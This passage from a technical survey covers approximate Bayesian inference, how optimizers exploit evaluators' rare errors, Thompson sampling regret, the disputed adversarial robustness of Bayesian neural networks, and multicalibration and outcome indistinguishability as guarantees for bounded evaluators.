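Another option is to keep the general problem but ask for less than the exact posterior. In *Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo*, Parulekar, Rout and colleagues (2025) prove what they believe is the first guarantee of this type for a polynomial-time algorithm. *Langevin sampling* repeatedly moves a point a small step in the direction that raises its probability fastest and adds a little random noise. It settles quickly within one cluster of probable points but can take exponentially long to cross to another.

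The algorithm first replaces the prior with a normal distribution. The posterior then has a single peak, so Langevin sampling finds it quickly. As sampling continues, the algorithm brings in the real prior, heavily blurred at first and then gradually less. The proof assumes that the prior has thin tails and a smoothly varying score, and that the measurement penalty is smooth and convex.

The output is close in *Kullback–Leibler divergence* to the posterior that would follow from a slightly blurred prior, which means that the two distributions give nearly the same probability to every event. It is also close to the true posterior in *Fisher divergence*, which compares only the slopes of the log-probabilities. When the Fisher divergence is small, the samples look right within each cluster, but the clusters may have the wrong weights.

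Suppose the prior puts half its probability on a normal cluster at (0, 0) and half on one at (20, 20), both with variance 1. A measurement of the second coordinate, with noise variance 19, gives 0. The true posterior then gives the cluster at (20, 20) a weight of about one in 22,000. A distribution that gave both clusters equal weight would have almost no Fisher divergence from this posterior. The condition on the blurred prior rules out this equal weighting, provided the blurring is slight enough to leave the clusters distinct.

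The guarantee is polynomial but very weak. Up to a constant factor, the bound on the Fisher divergence is d^(3/2) × κ^(−3/32), where κ is the factor by which the algorithm slows its move from the blurred prior to the real one. In 100 dimensions, ignoring the constant, κ would have to exceed 10³² to bring the bound below 1. The practical success of similar methods is therefore still unexplained.

Parulekar and colleagues point out that blurring a prior like (s, f(s)) enough destroys the link between s and f(s). The posterior under the blurred prior is then uniform over all possible s, so a sampler can meet the first condition by ignoring the observation and returning random bits.

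## What does an optimizer gain when the posterior is approximate?

An approximate posterior can be very close to the exact one and still badly misvalue some inputs. Suppose the exact posterior gives 99% probability to a hypothesis under which an input is worth 1, and 1% to a hypothesis under which it is worth −1,000. The expected value is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000), or about −9, so the evaluator should reject the input. If an approximation drops the unlikely hypothesis and gives the other 100%, the expected value becomes +1 and the evaluator accepts the input.

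The standard measure of the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σ q log(q/p), where p is the exact posterior and q the approximation. Here q gives probability 1 to a hypothesis whose exact posterior is 0.99, so the divergence is log(1/0.99), or about 0.01 *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. Dropping one of two equally likely hypotheses gives a divergence of 0.69 nats.

Suppose that one input in 10,000 carries this risk, and that every other input is worth 0.5 under both hypotheses. Averaged over all inputs, the approximation overstates the value by only 0.001. A test on 1,000 random inputs would miss every risky one nine times out of ten. But an optimizer that searches 100,000 inputs for the highest score will almost certainly find a risky one and select it, because the evaluator scores it 1 and everything else 0.5. The error on that input is 10, which is 10,000 times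 the average.

The optimizer need not aim at the evaluator's error to gain from it, provided that the risky inputs look slightly better than the rest in the usual case, as a risky loan does when it pays more interest. An optimizer with enough computing power to calculate the exact posterior could also search directly for inputs that the evaluator gets wrong.

### Why a small divergence doesn't limit the worst error

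For any input, the error in expected value is at most the total variation distance between the two posteriors, multiplied by the range of values the input could have. Here the distance is 0.01 and the range is 1,001, so the limit is 10.01, which equals the error above. If every input were worth between 0 and 1, the error could not exceed 0.01. The approximation is therefore harmless when the range is small, but an optimizer can search for inputs where it is large.

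The divergence gives a looser limit, because total variation can be as large as the square root of half the divergence. An evaluator that knows only that the divergence is 0.01 nats must allow for an error of about 7% of the range, which is 71 in this example.

Measuring the divergence the other way round, as KL(p‖q), gives infinity if the approximation assigns zero probability to something possible, but it can give a small number if the approximation assigns a tiny probability instead. An approximation that gives the bad hypothesis a probability of one in a million has a KL(p‖q) of only 0.08 nats, and the input's estimated value is still about +1. The *χ² divergence*, Σ p²/q − 1, does reveal the problem, since it is about 100 in this case. But to calculate it, the evaluator would need to know how much probability the exact posterior gives to the hypothesis that the approximation nearly rules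 out.

Some methods are especially prone to dropping modes, or separate clusters of probable hypotheses. *Variational inference* picks the distribution q from a family of simple distributions that minimises KL(q‖p), where p is the exact posterior. It is popular partly because it avoids computing the denominator in Bayes' rule. But KL(q‖p) heavily penalises putting probability where p has almost none, and only lightly penalises leaving out a cluster.

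Suppose the exact posterior p has two equally likely clusters, centred on −10 and 10, each with variance 1, and the approximation q must be a single normal distribution. Variational inference minimises KL(q‖p), which is 0.69 nats if q covers just one cluster and about 18 if q covers both with variance 101, so it settles on one cluster. *Expectation propagation* aims to minimise KL(p‖q), which is about 99 nats for the narrow distribution and 1.6 for the wide one, so it tends to spread over both.

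Langevin sampling can also miss a mode because it is slow to cross between clusters. Even a perfect sampler that draws 100 hypotheses has a 37% chance of missing a hypothesis with a probability of 1%.

### A learner that never tries the better option

In these examples the evaluator's evidence is fixed. An approximation can do more damage when it also determines what evidence the evaluator collects. *Thompson sampling* is a method for choosing repeatedly between options, called *arms*, whose average payoffs are unknown. In each round the learner draws one set of average payoffs from its posterior, picks the arm with the highest average payoff in that draw, and updates on the result.

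The learner's *regret* is its total loss compared with always picking the best arm. With an exact posterior, under standard conditions, regret after T rounds grows at most in proportion to √T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Linear regret means the learner keeps losing a fixed amount per round on average.

Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, ask whether regret stays below linear if the approximation's error never exceeds a constant ε. They measure the error with the *α-divergence*,

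D_α(P, Q) = (1 − ∫ p(x)^α q(x)^(1−α) dx) / (α(1 − α)),

where P is the exact posterior and Q the approximation. It becomes KL(Q‖P) as α approaches 0 and KL(P‖Q) as α approaches 1. A low α favours approximations that fit the largest mode, and a high α favours those that cover the whole posterior.

For α below 1, the constructed approximation drops a hypothesis, much as in the example above. It gives zero probability to every set of payoffs in which arm 1 is better than arm 2, so the learner always picks arm 2. Under the chosen prior, arm 1 pays the same as arm 2 plus an unknown bonus or penalty that is independent of arm 2's payoff, so payoffs from arm 2 give no information about which arm is better. If the probability that arm 2 is better starts at 99%, it stays there, and KL(Q‖P) stays at about 0.01 nats in every round.

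If arm 1 is actually better by 0.1, the learner loses 0.1 per round, or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. An exact sampler would try arm 1 about once in 100 rounds at first, and its posterior would soon shift towards that arm.

Under the learner's prior, this situation arises only 1% of the time, so the expected loss is much smaller, although it still grows linearly. The construction has no opponent, but an opponent who supplied the arms could make this situation the usual one.

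For α above 0, Phan and colleagues also construct an approximation that explores too much by moving a little probability from the region where arm 1 is better to the region where arm 2 is better. The permitted error allows the same shift in every round, so with α = 1 and ε = 0.01, the learner can pick arm 2 with probability at least 1% in every round, however strong the evidence against it becomes.

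For α of 0 or less, the learner can avoid linear regret by sometimes picking an arm at random. The probability of a random pick must fall towards zero, but slowly enough that the learner tries every arm infinitely often. A probability of 1/t in round t meets this condition and gives about ten random picks in the first 10,000 rounds. The exact posterior then concentrates on the best arm. The approximation must do the same, because any probability it keeps on another arm adds more to the divergence as that arm's exact posterior probability approaches zero.

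The theorem guarantees only that regret eventually grows more slowly than T, and this can take a long time. If the permitted error is 2 nats and the exact posterior gives arm 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being best, the approximation can still pick arm 2 about 18% of the time.

Phan and colleagues also simulated two arms with average payoffs of 0.6 and 0.5 and a prior that favoured the worse one. Over 100 rounds, a learner that shrank the posterior's spread to 0.3 of its true size mostly stayed with the worse arm, while one that widened the spread by a factor of 4.5 switched too often. Both did worse than exact sampling, and adding random picks helped only the learner with the narrowed posterior. Random picks also reduced the regret of variational inference in a test with 50 arms.

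This remedy depends on having few arms and on seeing the true payoff of each pick. An evaluator's random picks are unlikely to include the rare input that an optimizer would find, and if choosing that input loses 1,000, so does trying it to learn its value.

### The case for Bayesian neural networks

Neural networks provide a practical test of approximate posteriors. A *Bayesian neural network* has a posterior over its weights instead of one fixed set, and it predicts by averaging the outputs of many networks sampled from that posterior. Several researchers have argued that such networks resist adversarial examples without special training.

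In 2018, Yarin Gal and Lewis Smith derived conditions under which an idealised Bayesian neural network has no adversarial examples. Networks that fit the training data agree on inputs similar to that data and can disagree elsewhere, so an ideal Bayesian network should be uncertain about an unfamiliar input instead of confidently wrong. The network also has to respect the symmetries of the data, for instance by giving the same label to a digit and a slightly rotated copy of it. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, object that it is unclear how to check this condition in practice, since it covers all the symmetries of the data.

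Most attacks use the gradient to find the direction in which a small change to the input raises the network's error fastest, then move the input that way. Carbone and colleagues argue that these gradients cancel out when averaged over the posterior, in the limit of very large networks and unlimited data.

In a simple example, inputs have two coordinates, x and y, and in the training data y is always 0 and the label is the sign of x. The function x + cy fits this data perfectly for any c. Suppose the posterior gives equal probability to c = 5 and c = −5. Each function alone is easy to fool. With c = 5, for example, an attacker can change the output from 1 to −0.5 by moving the input from (1, 0) to (1, −0.3). But the average of the two functions is x, so changing y does not affect the average.

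In the general argument, the training data lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the input space. A fully trained network makes no errors on this surface, so the gradient can only point away from it. For every such network, another agrees with it on the surface but has the opposite gradient at a given point. If the prior favours neither, the two gradients cancel.

The cancellation can fail when the posterior is approximate. In the two-coordinate example, variational inference might keep only c = 5, with a penalty of 0.69 nats, and the attack would work again. Carbone and colleagues still expected approximations that need less computation to give some protection, and they doubted that the exact posterior was the only average that produces the cancellation.

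In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) describe the cancellation in the earlier paper as a conjecture and prove it for infinitely wide networks. Their proof assumes that the data lie on a flat surface and uses the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network behaves as a *Gaussian process*, a distribution over functions that is easier to analyse. They also report that Bayesian networks withstood gradient-free attacks better than ordinary networks did.

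Even complete cancellation at the original input would not prove that the network is robust. For example, y² has zero slope at y = 0 but rises on both sides. An adversarial example can be anywhere within the permitted distance, and an attacker can start the search from a nearby point.

The first experiments seemed to confirm the theory. Carbone and colleagues used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST. They sampled some networks with *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, which simulates a particle moving through the space of possible weights and samples from the exact posterior if it runs for long enough. For other networks, they approximated the posterior with variational inference. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. On MNIST, the networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo still classified 97% of 500 images correctly under *projected gradient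 descent*, an attack that takes many small steps along the gradient.

However, randomly raising or lowering each pixel by 0.1 reduced accuracy on the same networks to 85%. The random changes also did more damage than the gradient attacks in both Fashion-MNIST tests. Carbone and colleagues took this as a sign that the gradients had vanished. The results also show that the gradient attacks missed errors, so the 97% overstated the networks' robustness.

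Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, also reported large gains in robustness. On German traffic signs, one attack left an ordinary network with 2% accuracy and the best Bayesian network with 79%. But they had optimized the altered images against the ordinary network, so the attack did not target the Bayesian network's own errors.

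### The re-evaluation

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) checked the published code behind four papers that claimed Bayesian neural networks were robust, and found errors that weakened the attacks or distorted the tests.

One error, the double softmax, appeared in all of them. A *softmax* turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. Bayesian networks average probabilities, so they apply the softmax before averaging, but standard attack software applies it again to the result. With ten classes, the second softmax turns a prediction of 100% into 23%, which gives the attack a much weaker signal.

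The attacks coded by Carbone and colleagues and by Bortolussi and colleagues also averaged the gradients of the separate networks instead of using the gradient of their averaged prediction. The raw scores were so large that rounding turned many gradients into exact zeros, which means some of the vanishing was an artefact of computer arithmetic.

Feng and colleagues corrected these errors and attacked networks built with the same code. On MNIST, accuracy under a 40-step attack fell to 2.2% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.1% for variational inference, compared with the published 97.0% and 93.8%. These results are not directly comparable, because Feng and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and the 2020 paper allowed 0.1. In separate tests of their own networks with smaller pixel changes, Bayesian networks had no marked advantage over ordinary ones.

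The other two papers had further problems:

- In a 2018 paper by Smith and Gal on detecting adversarial images of cats and dogs, the code clipped the noisy comparison images to the wrong range. It also left a setting on that could let the detector use statistics from a whole batch of similar images. After corrections, the detector did no better than chance. This was a different paper from the one with the idealised argument.
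- In a 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues on a training method meant to improve robustness, the attack targeted one randomly sampled network instead of the average, with steps thousands of times larger than the permitted change. Accuracy at a change of 0.3 was 3.6% with the original test and 0.04% with the corrected one.

Feng and colleagues then trained new networks with four inference methods: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, *Monte Carlo dropout* (which switches off random units at prediction time), and two forms of variational inference, one over the weights and the other over the functions the network computes. The attacker knew the whole model and could sample from its posterior. It could change each pixel by up to 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly before and after a 40-step attack.

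| Inference method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.3 → 0.6 | 92.3 → 6.7 | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4 → 0.5 | 93.0 → 5.4 | 94.1 → 4.2 |
| Variational, over weights | 99.2 → 0.6 | 92.6 → 5.5 | 94.8 → 5.3 |
| Variational, over functions | 99.3 → 0.6 | 92.6 → 5.5 | 93.5 → 5.2 |
| Ordinary network | 99.3 → 1.1 | 92.3 → 8.0 | 93.5 → 4.7 |

The CIFAR-10 results are for ResNet-18, which was too large for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and the other results are for a small convolutional network. Every attacked network did worse than random guessing, which would be right 10% of the time.

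Feng and colleagues also tested whether the networks' uncertainty could reveal an attack. They mixed equal numbers of clean and altered images, rejected the images each network was least sure of, and averaged its accuracy on the rest over all rejection rates. A perfect detector scores 87.5%, a random one 50% and the worst possible one 12.5%. Their strongest attack first changed the predicted label and then lowered the network's uncertainty. Under this attack, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60% on MNIST and the other methods scored between 18% and 27%. On Fashion-MNIST, it scored 41% and the others between 24% and 29%.

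An attacker can also use uncertainty to make the evaluator reject good inputs. In another test, half the images were of the wrong kind, such as clothing shown to a digit classifier. Small changes to the clothing images made the networks more certain about them than about real digits, so the networks rejected the digits first.

Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theoretical analysis in the infinite limit. They dispute that it explains how real networks behave.

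### Poor inference or a wrong model?

More accurate inference did not make these networks noticeably harder to fool, though it should have if poor inference caused these failures. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo comes closest to the exact posterior of the methods available for networks of this size, but it was about as accurate under attack as methods that need less computation. In 2021, Arno Blaas also compared it with ordinary training on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and found no difference in robustness.

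The likely explanation is that the model is wrong. The training data contain only unaltered images, and the usual prior over weights doesn't encode that a slightly altered 7 is still a 7. Exact inference cannot correct this. In the two-coordinate example, if the prior gives c = 5 a probability of 70% and c = −5 a probability of 30%, the exact average is x + 2y. Moving the input from (1, 0) to (1, −0.6) then changes its label, even though the evaluator has made no approximation.

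However, the experiments do not rule out poor inference as a contributing cause. Feng and colleagues describe one Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run that used 10,000 MNIST images, discarded 100 samples and kept the next 100, with 20 steps of size 0.001 per sample. That is a short path through a space with about 100,000 dimensions, so the samples may all come from one small region. The run reached about 96% accuracy, below the 99.3% in the table, so some other runs may have been longer or used more data. The detection scores also suggest that better inference helps somewhat, since Hamiltonian Monte Carlo recognised altered images better than the methods that need less computation, although it did not label them better.

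The attacks also took little computation. Each one ran for 40 steps with ten sampled networks per step, or about 400 gradient calculations per image, while the evaluator ran 100 sampled networks per prediction. The optimizer therefore needed perhaps ten times the evaluator's computation, a much smaller gap than in the hardness theorems. An evaluator with ten times the computation could average over 1,000 networks, but if the model is wrong, the average would converge on the same wrong answer.

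## What does a predictor guarantee if it passes every test in a limited class?

An evaluator that cannot compute the exact posterior, or whose model of the world is wrong, can instead use a predictor that passes every test in a stated list, called the *test class*. Whoever builds the evaluator chooses the tests to fit the data and computing power they have. This approach requires past cases with recorded outcomes, but not a correct prior.

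Let y be an outcome that is either 0 or 1, such as whether a borrower repays a loan. The predictor gives each case x a probability p(x) that y is 1. The true probability, given everything the evaluator can observe about the case, is p*(x). If those facts determine the outcome, p*(x) is 0 or 1, even if nobody can work out which. People observe outcomes but never p*.

### Calibration

The simplest test is *calibration*. A predictor is perfectly calibrated if, for every value v that it uses,

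E[ y | p(x) = v ] = v.

It rains on 60% of the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain. Another forecaster can give one of those days a 30% chance and also be calibrated, because each forecaster's calibration is an average over a different set of days.

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) illustrates the practical value of calibration with the decision to carry an umbrella. The loss is 0.1 for carrying it on a dry day and 0.9 for going without it on a wet day, so carrying it is worthwhile when the chance of rain is at least 10%. Someone relying only on the forecast should use this threshold with any calibrated forecaster, even one whose forecasts are far from p*. On days with a 40% forecast, the average loss is 0.06 with the umbrella and 0.36 without it, exactly as the forecast implies.

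However, a predictor can easily be calibrated without being informative. Suppose a population has two equal groups, A and B, and the outcome is 1 for 20% of A and 60% of B. A predictor that gives everyone a probability of 0.4 is perfectly calibrated, because 0.4 is the overall rate. But its prediction is 0.2 too high for group A and 0.2 too low for group B. Anyone who compares the groups will notice these errors.

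Overall accuracy can hide the same kind of error. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Hu, Peale and Reingold, 2022) describes a lending classifier that misclassifies 1% of the majority and 40% of a minority that makes up a tenth of the population. Its overall error rate is only about 5%.

### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Multicalibration*, require predictions to be calibrated on every subgroup in a class C, which can be very large and contain overlapping groups. They wanted to prevent discrimination that training introduces even when the data are accurate. Membership in each group must be efficiently computable from a case's features x, so "borrowers under 30 with two earlier loans" can be a group, but "borrowers who will repay" usually can't.

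The weaker of their two conditions, *multiaccuracy*, requires the average prediction to be right within a tolerance α on every group S in C:

| E[ p*(x) | x ∈ S ] − E[ p(x) | x ∈ S ] | ≤ α.

The first term equals the fraction of the group with outcome 1, so a learner can estimate it from data without knowing p*.

*Multicalibration* requires the predictions to be calibrated within each group:

| E[ p*(x) | x ∈ S, p(x) = v ] − v | ≤ α for every S in C and every value v.

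The formal definition ignores values that the predictor gives to only a tiny part of a group, because the data would contain too few such cases to check. The ignored cases make up at most a fraction α of any group.

Suppose the outcome is 1 for 20% of people in group A and 60% of people in group B. A predictor gives 0.6 to everyone in B, 0 to a randomly chosen half of A, and 0.4 to the other half. Its average prediction in each group is right, so it is multiaccurate for A and B. But it isn't multicalibrated, because the outcome is 1 for 20% of the people in A who received 0 and 20% of those who received 0.4.

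Multicalibration also helps people whose loss functions differ from those the predictor's designer had in mind. Gopalan and Hu describe a 2022 result on *omniprediction*, the use of a single predictor for a large family of loss functions. If the predictor is multicalibrated for a rich enough class of groups, it does about as well on each of those loss functions as the best rule in a benchmark class.

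### Correcting the predictor until no test fails

A learner can reach multiaccuracy or multicalibration by repeatedly correcting its predictions wherever a test fails. For multiaccuracy, it looks for a group where the average prediction is off by more than α and shifts every prediction in that group by the size of the gap. For multicalibration, it does the same for the members of a group who received the same prediction.

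In the two-group example, the learner starts by predicting 0.4 for everyone. It finds that its predictions for group A are 0.2 too high, so it lowers them to 0.2. If everyone in A has a true probability of 0.2, the squared error (p* − p)² in that group falls from 0.04 to 0. Since A is half the population, the average squared error over the whole population falls by 0.02. Raising the predictions for group B to 0.6 lowers it by another 0.02.

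The fall is the same if people within a group have different true probabilities. If the gap on a group S is δ, shifting the predictions by δ lowers the average squared error by

Pr[x ∈ S] × (2δ × δ − δ²) = Pr[x ∈ S] × δ².

The corrections must end because each one lowers the average squared error, which cannot fall below zero. Starting from a constant prediction of 0.4, the error is at most 0.24. If the learner corrects only gaps above 0.1 in groups that contain at least a tenth of the population, each correction lowers the error by at least 0.001, so there can be at most 240 corrections, however complicated p* is.

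Correcting one group can undo the correction of another. Suppose the class also contains a group made up of 80% of A and 20% of B. After the first two corrections, the average prediction for this group is 0.28. If its actual rate is 0.33, the learner adds 0.05 to every member's prediction, which raises the average in A from 0.20 to 0.24. With a tolerance below 0.04, it must then correct A again. Both corrections still lower the squared error, by 0.00125 and 0.0008, so the learner can't return to an earlier set of predictions.

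The learner can track its progress in the data, because

E[(y − p(x))²] = E[(p(x) − p*(x))²] + E[(y − p*(x))²],

and the last term doesn't depend on p. In the two-group example, the left side falls from 0.24 to 0.22 and then to 0.20. The remaining 0.20 might be pure chance. It might also come from a pattern that determines every outcome but is too complicated for the groups in the class to pick up. As Gopalan and Hu point out, the squared error alone can't distinguish these cases.

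### Comparing real outcomes with simulated ones

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, replace groups with tests of any kind. They treat the predictor as a simulator that produces an outcome for a case x by tossing a coin that lands on 1 with probability p(x). A test A receives a case and an outcome, which may be real or simulated, and outputs 0 or 1. The predictor is *outcome indistinguishable* for a test class, with tolerance ε, if every test A in the class satisfies

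| Pr[ A(x, y) = 1 ] − Pr[ A(x, ỹ) = 1 ] | ≤ ε,

where y is the real outcome and ỹ the simulated one. This is like computational indistinguishability, but for a fixed list of tests and a tolerance that need not be negligible. The case x is a random draw from the population, which an input that an optimizer has selected is not.

A predictor passes a test if the test outputs 1 about equally often on real and simulated outcomes, so an output of 1 is not itself a pass. For example, one test outputs 1 when the person is in group A and the outcome is 1. It outputs 1 on 10% of real outcomes and, if the predictor always predicts 0.4, on 20% of simulated ones, so its advantage is 0.1.

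Requiring a predictor p to pass tests that compare its probabilities with the true probabilities p* would be too demanding. Suppose a test receives a real outcome together with either p*(x) or p(x), and outputs 0 with probability equal to the distance between the outcome and the probability it received. If p* is always 0 or 1, the test never outputs 0 when it receives p*(x), so p passes only if it is within ε of p* on average. If p* is also a pseudorandom function, no efficient learner can find such a predictor.

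### Four levels of access

Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits a program that predicts five-year survival. The board reads patient files with either real or simulated outcomes. The strength of its tests depends on what else it can see. In the table, s is the size of a test in logic gates, q is the number of predictions a test may ask for, and d is the number of bits that describe a case.

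| Level | What a test sees besides the case and outcome | Equivalent group condition | Size of predictor that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | nothing | multiaccuracy | order of s/ε² |
| Sample access | the prediction for that case | multicalibration | order of s/ε² |
| Oracle access | predictions for any cases it chooses | – | s × q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code access | the predictor's full description | – | d^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

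The equivalences hold because groups can be translated into tests and tests into groups. A group S becomes the test that outputs 1 when the case is in S and the outcome is 1. This test's advantage is the gap on S multiplied by S's share of the population, which is 0.2 × 0.5 in the example. A test becomes two groups: the cases for which it would output 1 if the outcome were 0, and the cases for which it would output 1 if the outcome were 1. If the gap on each group is at most ε/2, the test's advantage is at most ε.

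For sample access, the same translation treats people with the same rounded prediction as a group, and the tolerance must be much smaller. To keep the gap to at most 0.1 on every group that contains at least a tenth of the population, a tolerance of 0.01 is enough for multiaccuracy. For multicalibration with predictions rounded to ten values, the proof requires a tolerance of 0.0001.

A predictor that passes tests on single cases has a weaker guarantee against an auditor who examines many cases together. Dwork and colleagues prove that, for tests with oracle access, a tolerance of ε/m on single cases guarantees a tolerance of ε on m cases at once. To guarantee a tolerance of 0.1 against an auditor who compares 100 files, this result requires a tolerance of 0.001 on single files.

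They also show that oracle access helps only if the auditor chooses its queries after seeing the case. Suppose an auditor instead queries the predictor in advance, keeps t bits of notes, and then sees the prediction only for the case at hand. A set of 2^t sample-access tests of the same size, one for each possible set of notes, would be just as powerful.

### How many examples the tests require

Dwork and colleagues' learning method starts with a prediction of ½ for every case and corrects it whenever a test's advantage exceeds a tolerance ε. Each correction lowers the average squared error, which starts at no more than 0.25, by at least ¾ε². The method therefore makes at most 1/(3ε²) corrections, which is 33 for ε = 0.1 and 3,333 for ε = 0.01.

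According to Hu and colleagues, the method needs on the order of

ε⁻⁴ × log( |𝒜| / (εδ) )

examples to succeed with probability 1 − δ, where |𝒜| is the number of tests. The power of four reflects about 1/ε² rounds with about 1/ε² examples in each. With 1,000 tests, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 122,000 examples, ignoring the constant. Doubling the number of tests adds only about 7,000. Reducing the tolerance to 0.01 raises the total to about 1.5 billion.

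Hu and colleagues replace the logarithm of the number of tests with the *fat-shattering dimension* of the class and prove a matching lower bound. This dimension is roughly the largest number of cases on which the tests can produce every pattern of clearly high and clearly low values. For example, there are infinitely many tests of the form "income is below t and the outcome is 1", so the logarithm is infinite. But the dimension is 1, because any test that includes the richer of two people with outcome 1 also includes the poorer. So a learner can satisfy all of these tests with a limited amount of data.

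The number of examples also depends on what the learner already knows. Suppose it knows that the true probability p* is 0 on half of the cases and knows nothing about the other half. It then needs no data to pass tests that look only at the first half, but passing the full set of tests on the second half takes as much data as learning p* there.

A learner with too little data for accurate predictions overall can still choose tests for the errors that matter most. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a self-driving car has to recognise obstructions on the road. A classifier with a 1% error rate could miss every large obstruction if these appear in less than 1% of images. A test that outputs 1 when there is a large obstruction and the outcome is "obstructed" would detect this failure. Hu and colleagues argue that a predictor with an average error of 0.2, on which no chosen test has an advantage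 above 0.01, can be preferable to one with an average error of 0.1 on which a chosen test has an advantage of 0.1.

### How much computation it takes to find a failing test

In every round, the learner must find a test that the predictor fails or establish that there is none. The simplest way is to try every test, which is feasible when the class is modest. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are 20,000 groups defined by the values of one or two attributes, and a computer can check them all quickly. But every subset of the attributes defines a parity, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ parities, too many to try. As with robust empirical risk minimisation, the amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of tests, while the time needed to try them all grows with the number itself.

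A faster search would have to solve *weak agnostic learning*. In this problem, some rule in a class agrees with the labels noticeably more often than chance, and the learner has to find a rule that also does, though not necessarily the same one. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), the longer version of Hebert-Johnson and colleagues' paper, proves that an efficient weak agnostic learner for the class gives an efficient way to learn a multicalibrated predictor, and vice versa.

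Under the noisy parity assumption, no efficient learner can find a predictor that passes every test in some natural-looking classes, even though a small one exists and a modest amount of data determines it. Suppose an outcome is 1 with probability 0.9 if a secret parity of the input bits is odd, and 0.1 if it is even. The class contains, for every parity, the group of inputs where it is odd and the group where it is even. A predictor that is multiaccurate within 0.1 must average at least 0.8 where the secret parity is odd and at most 0.2 where it is even. Guessing "odd" with the predicted probability would then be right about the secret parity of a new input at least 80% of the time. An efficient learner that found such a predictor would therefore contradict the assumption.

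### Why stronger access needs a larger predictor

With no access or sample access, each correction adds one failed test to the predictor, so at a tolerance of 0.1 the finished predictor computes a weighted sum of at most 33 tests. Its size depends on the tests and the tolerance, not on p*, which may be arbitrarily complicated.

With oracle access, the failed test may have queried the predictor. The corrected predictor has to include a copy of the previous predictor for each query, so if each test makes q queries, the size grows by a factor of about q every round. With ten queries per test, 33 rounds could multiply the size by 10³³. With code access, a test's running time may grow as a power of the predictor's length. If the power is 2, each round roughly squares the size, and ten rounds raise the starting size to about the power 1,024.

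These are upper limits, and Dwork and colleagues give evidence that no construction can do much better in general for oracle access. Their argument uses *cliques*, sets of points in a network that are all connected to one another. Counting cliques of k points in a network of n points is believed to take time n^(ck) for some constant c > 0. With 1,000 points and k = 10, trying every set would take about 10²³ steps, and the known shortcuts still leave an exponent proportional to k.

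The cases fall into parts. In the first part, each outcome is one bit derived from the number of triangles, or cliques of three, in a network. In the second part, the bit is derived in the same way from the number of cliques of four, in the third from the number of cliques of five, and so on. Each part has its own test, which checks whether the outcome is correct.

A test with oracle access can use the predictor for most of the computation needed to count cliques of four. For each point in the network, it queries the predictor for the number of triangles among that point's neighbours. It then adds the answers and divides by four, since each clique of four is counted once for each of its points. A predictor that passes the first test must be right about triangles in most networks, and the second test can correct for occasional wrong answers by making several related queries. The test for cliques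 of five uses the predictor's answers about cliques of four, and so on for larger cliques.

Every test runs in about n³ steps, but at a tolerance of 1/(100k), or 0.001 for k = 10, the predictor has to solve the hardest counting problem to pass them all. In this example, passing the tests is nearly as hard as computing p* itself. A second result relies only on the weaker assumption that efficient randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem that a computer with a modest amount of memory can, but it requires a tolerance that shrinks as the cases get longer and a population of cases that is hard to sample from.

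Dwork and colleagues conclude that courts and regulators should let auditors query risk-prediction algorithms, because historical predictions alone allow only weaker tests. Their work also shows a limit on what the builder of a bounded evaluator can achieve. In some worlds, no small predictor can pass all the tests of an auditor with query access, even if every test is simple.

### The link to pseudorandomness

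Outcome indistinguishability reverses the roles in a pseudorandom generator by letting a simple random model stand in for a complicated deterministic reality. Suppose each case x has outcome F(x), where F is a pseudorandom function. Each outcome is fixed and can be computed with the key. Yet a predictor that assigns probability ½ to every case passes every efficient test run without the key, because F(x) looks like a fresh coin toss to such a test.

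A predictor that passes every test in a limited class can still be off by ½ on every case, as when p* is always 0 or 1 and the predictor always gives ½. Passing guarantees only that nobody limited to those tests can predict better than it does. If a multicalibrated predictor gives ½ to a large set of cases, then in any group from the class that covers a reasonable share of the set, about half of those cases have outcome 1. Knowing that a case in the set belongs to such a group therefore doesn't help anyone guess its outcome.

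Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan used the same kind of correction argument in 2009. They proved that for any function with values between 0 and 1, a limited number of tests in a class can be combined into a second function that no test in the class can distinguish from the original. Multiaccuracy is essentially this condition for groups. Gopalan and Hu list recent papers that in turn apply multicalibration to pseudorandomness and computational complexity.

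The correction argument also applies when the evaluator gains information over time. If a hospital adds a new blood test to its records, predictions that previously passed may now fail, because the evaluator can use the new result to detect errors it missed before. Dwork and colleagues point out that the learner can continue from its current predictor instead of starting again. Every useful addition leads to corrections that bring the predictions closer to p*, so additions that make a large difference can't happen often.

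### Measures of calibration that cost less

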